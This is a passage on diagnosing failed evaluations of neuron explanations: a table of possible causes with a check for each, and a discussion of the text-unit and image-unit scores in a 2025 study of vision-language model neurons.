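A written ground truth needs no code, but it can fail for similar reasons, and for several others.

| Possible cause | Test |
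|---|---|
| There are too few people, units or images | Calculate an interval for the gap and enlarge the test if it is wide |
| The judge can guess the answers without help | Choose cases in which the obvious guess is wrong |
| The judge doesn't understand or use the text | State the answers outright and see whether the score rises |
| The measure doesn't respond to errors | Damage the correct labels, as Oikarinen and colleagues do |
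| The test images are too alike | Include images with weak, medium and strong responses |
| The baseline text is partly right | Replace it with a text on an unrelated subject |
| The ground truth is wrong | Repeat the test on a detector with built-in behaviour |

Telling the judge the answers is a good first step because it takes little effort. If the judge still predicts badly after reading exactly which images get a high response, no explanation can do well in that test.

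*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) generated explanations of units from either five of the examples that activated the unit most strongly or five random ones, then measured how well each explanation predicted the unit's responses. For units that process text, explanations from the strongly activating examples scored 0.240 and those from random examples scored 0.149. For units that process images, the scores were 0.160 and 0.140, so using strongly activating examples gave almost no advantage, possibly in part because the test images were too alike.

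All the test examples came from the 20 that activated the unit most strongly, so the test gave little credit for correctly separating strong responses from weak ones. That can't fully explain why the gap was much smaller for image units than for text units, because the same restriction applied to both. The image units may be harder to describe, or the model that predicts responses may be worse at handling pictures. Neither explanation in this test was a ground truth. Scoring a correct description of an image unit with built-in behaviour would help to show whether the explanations or the test are at fault.
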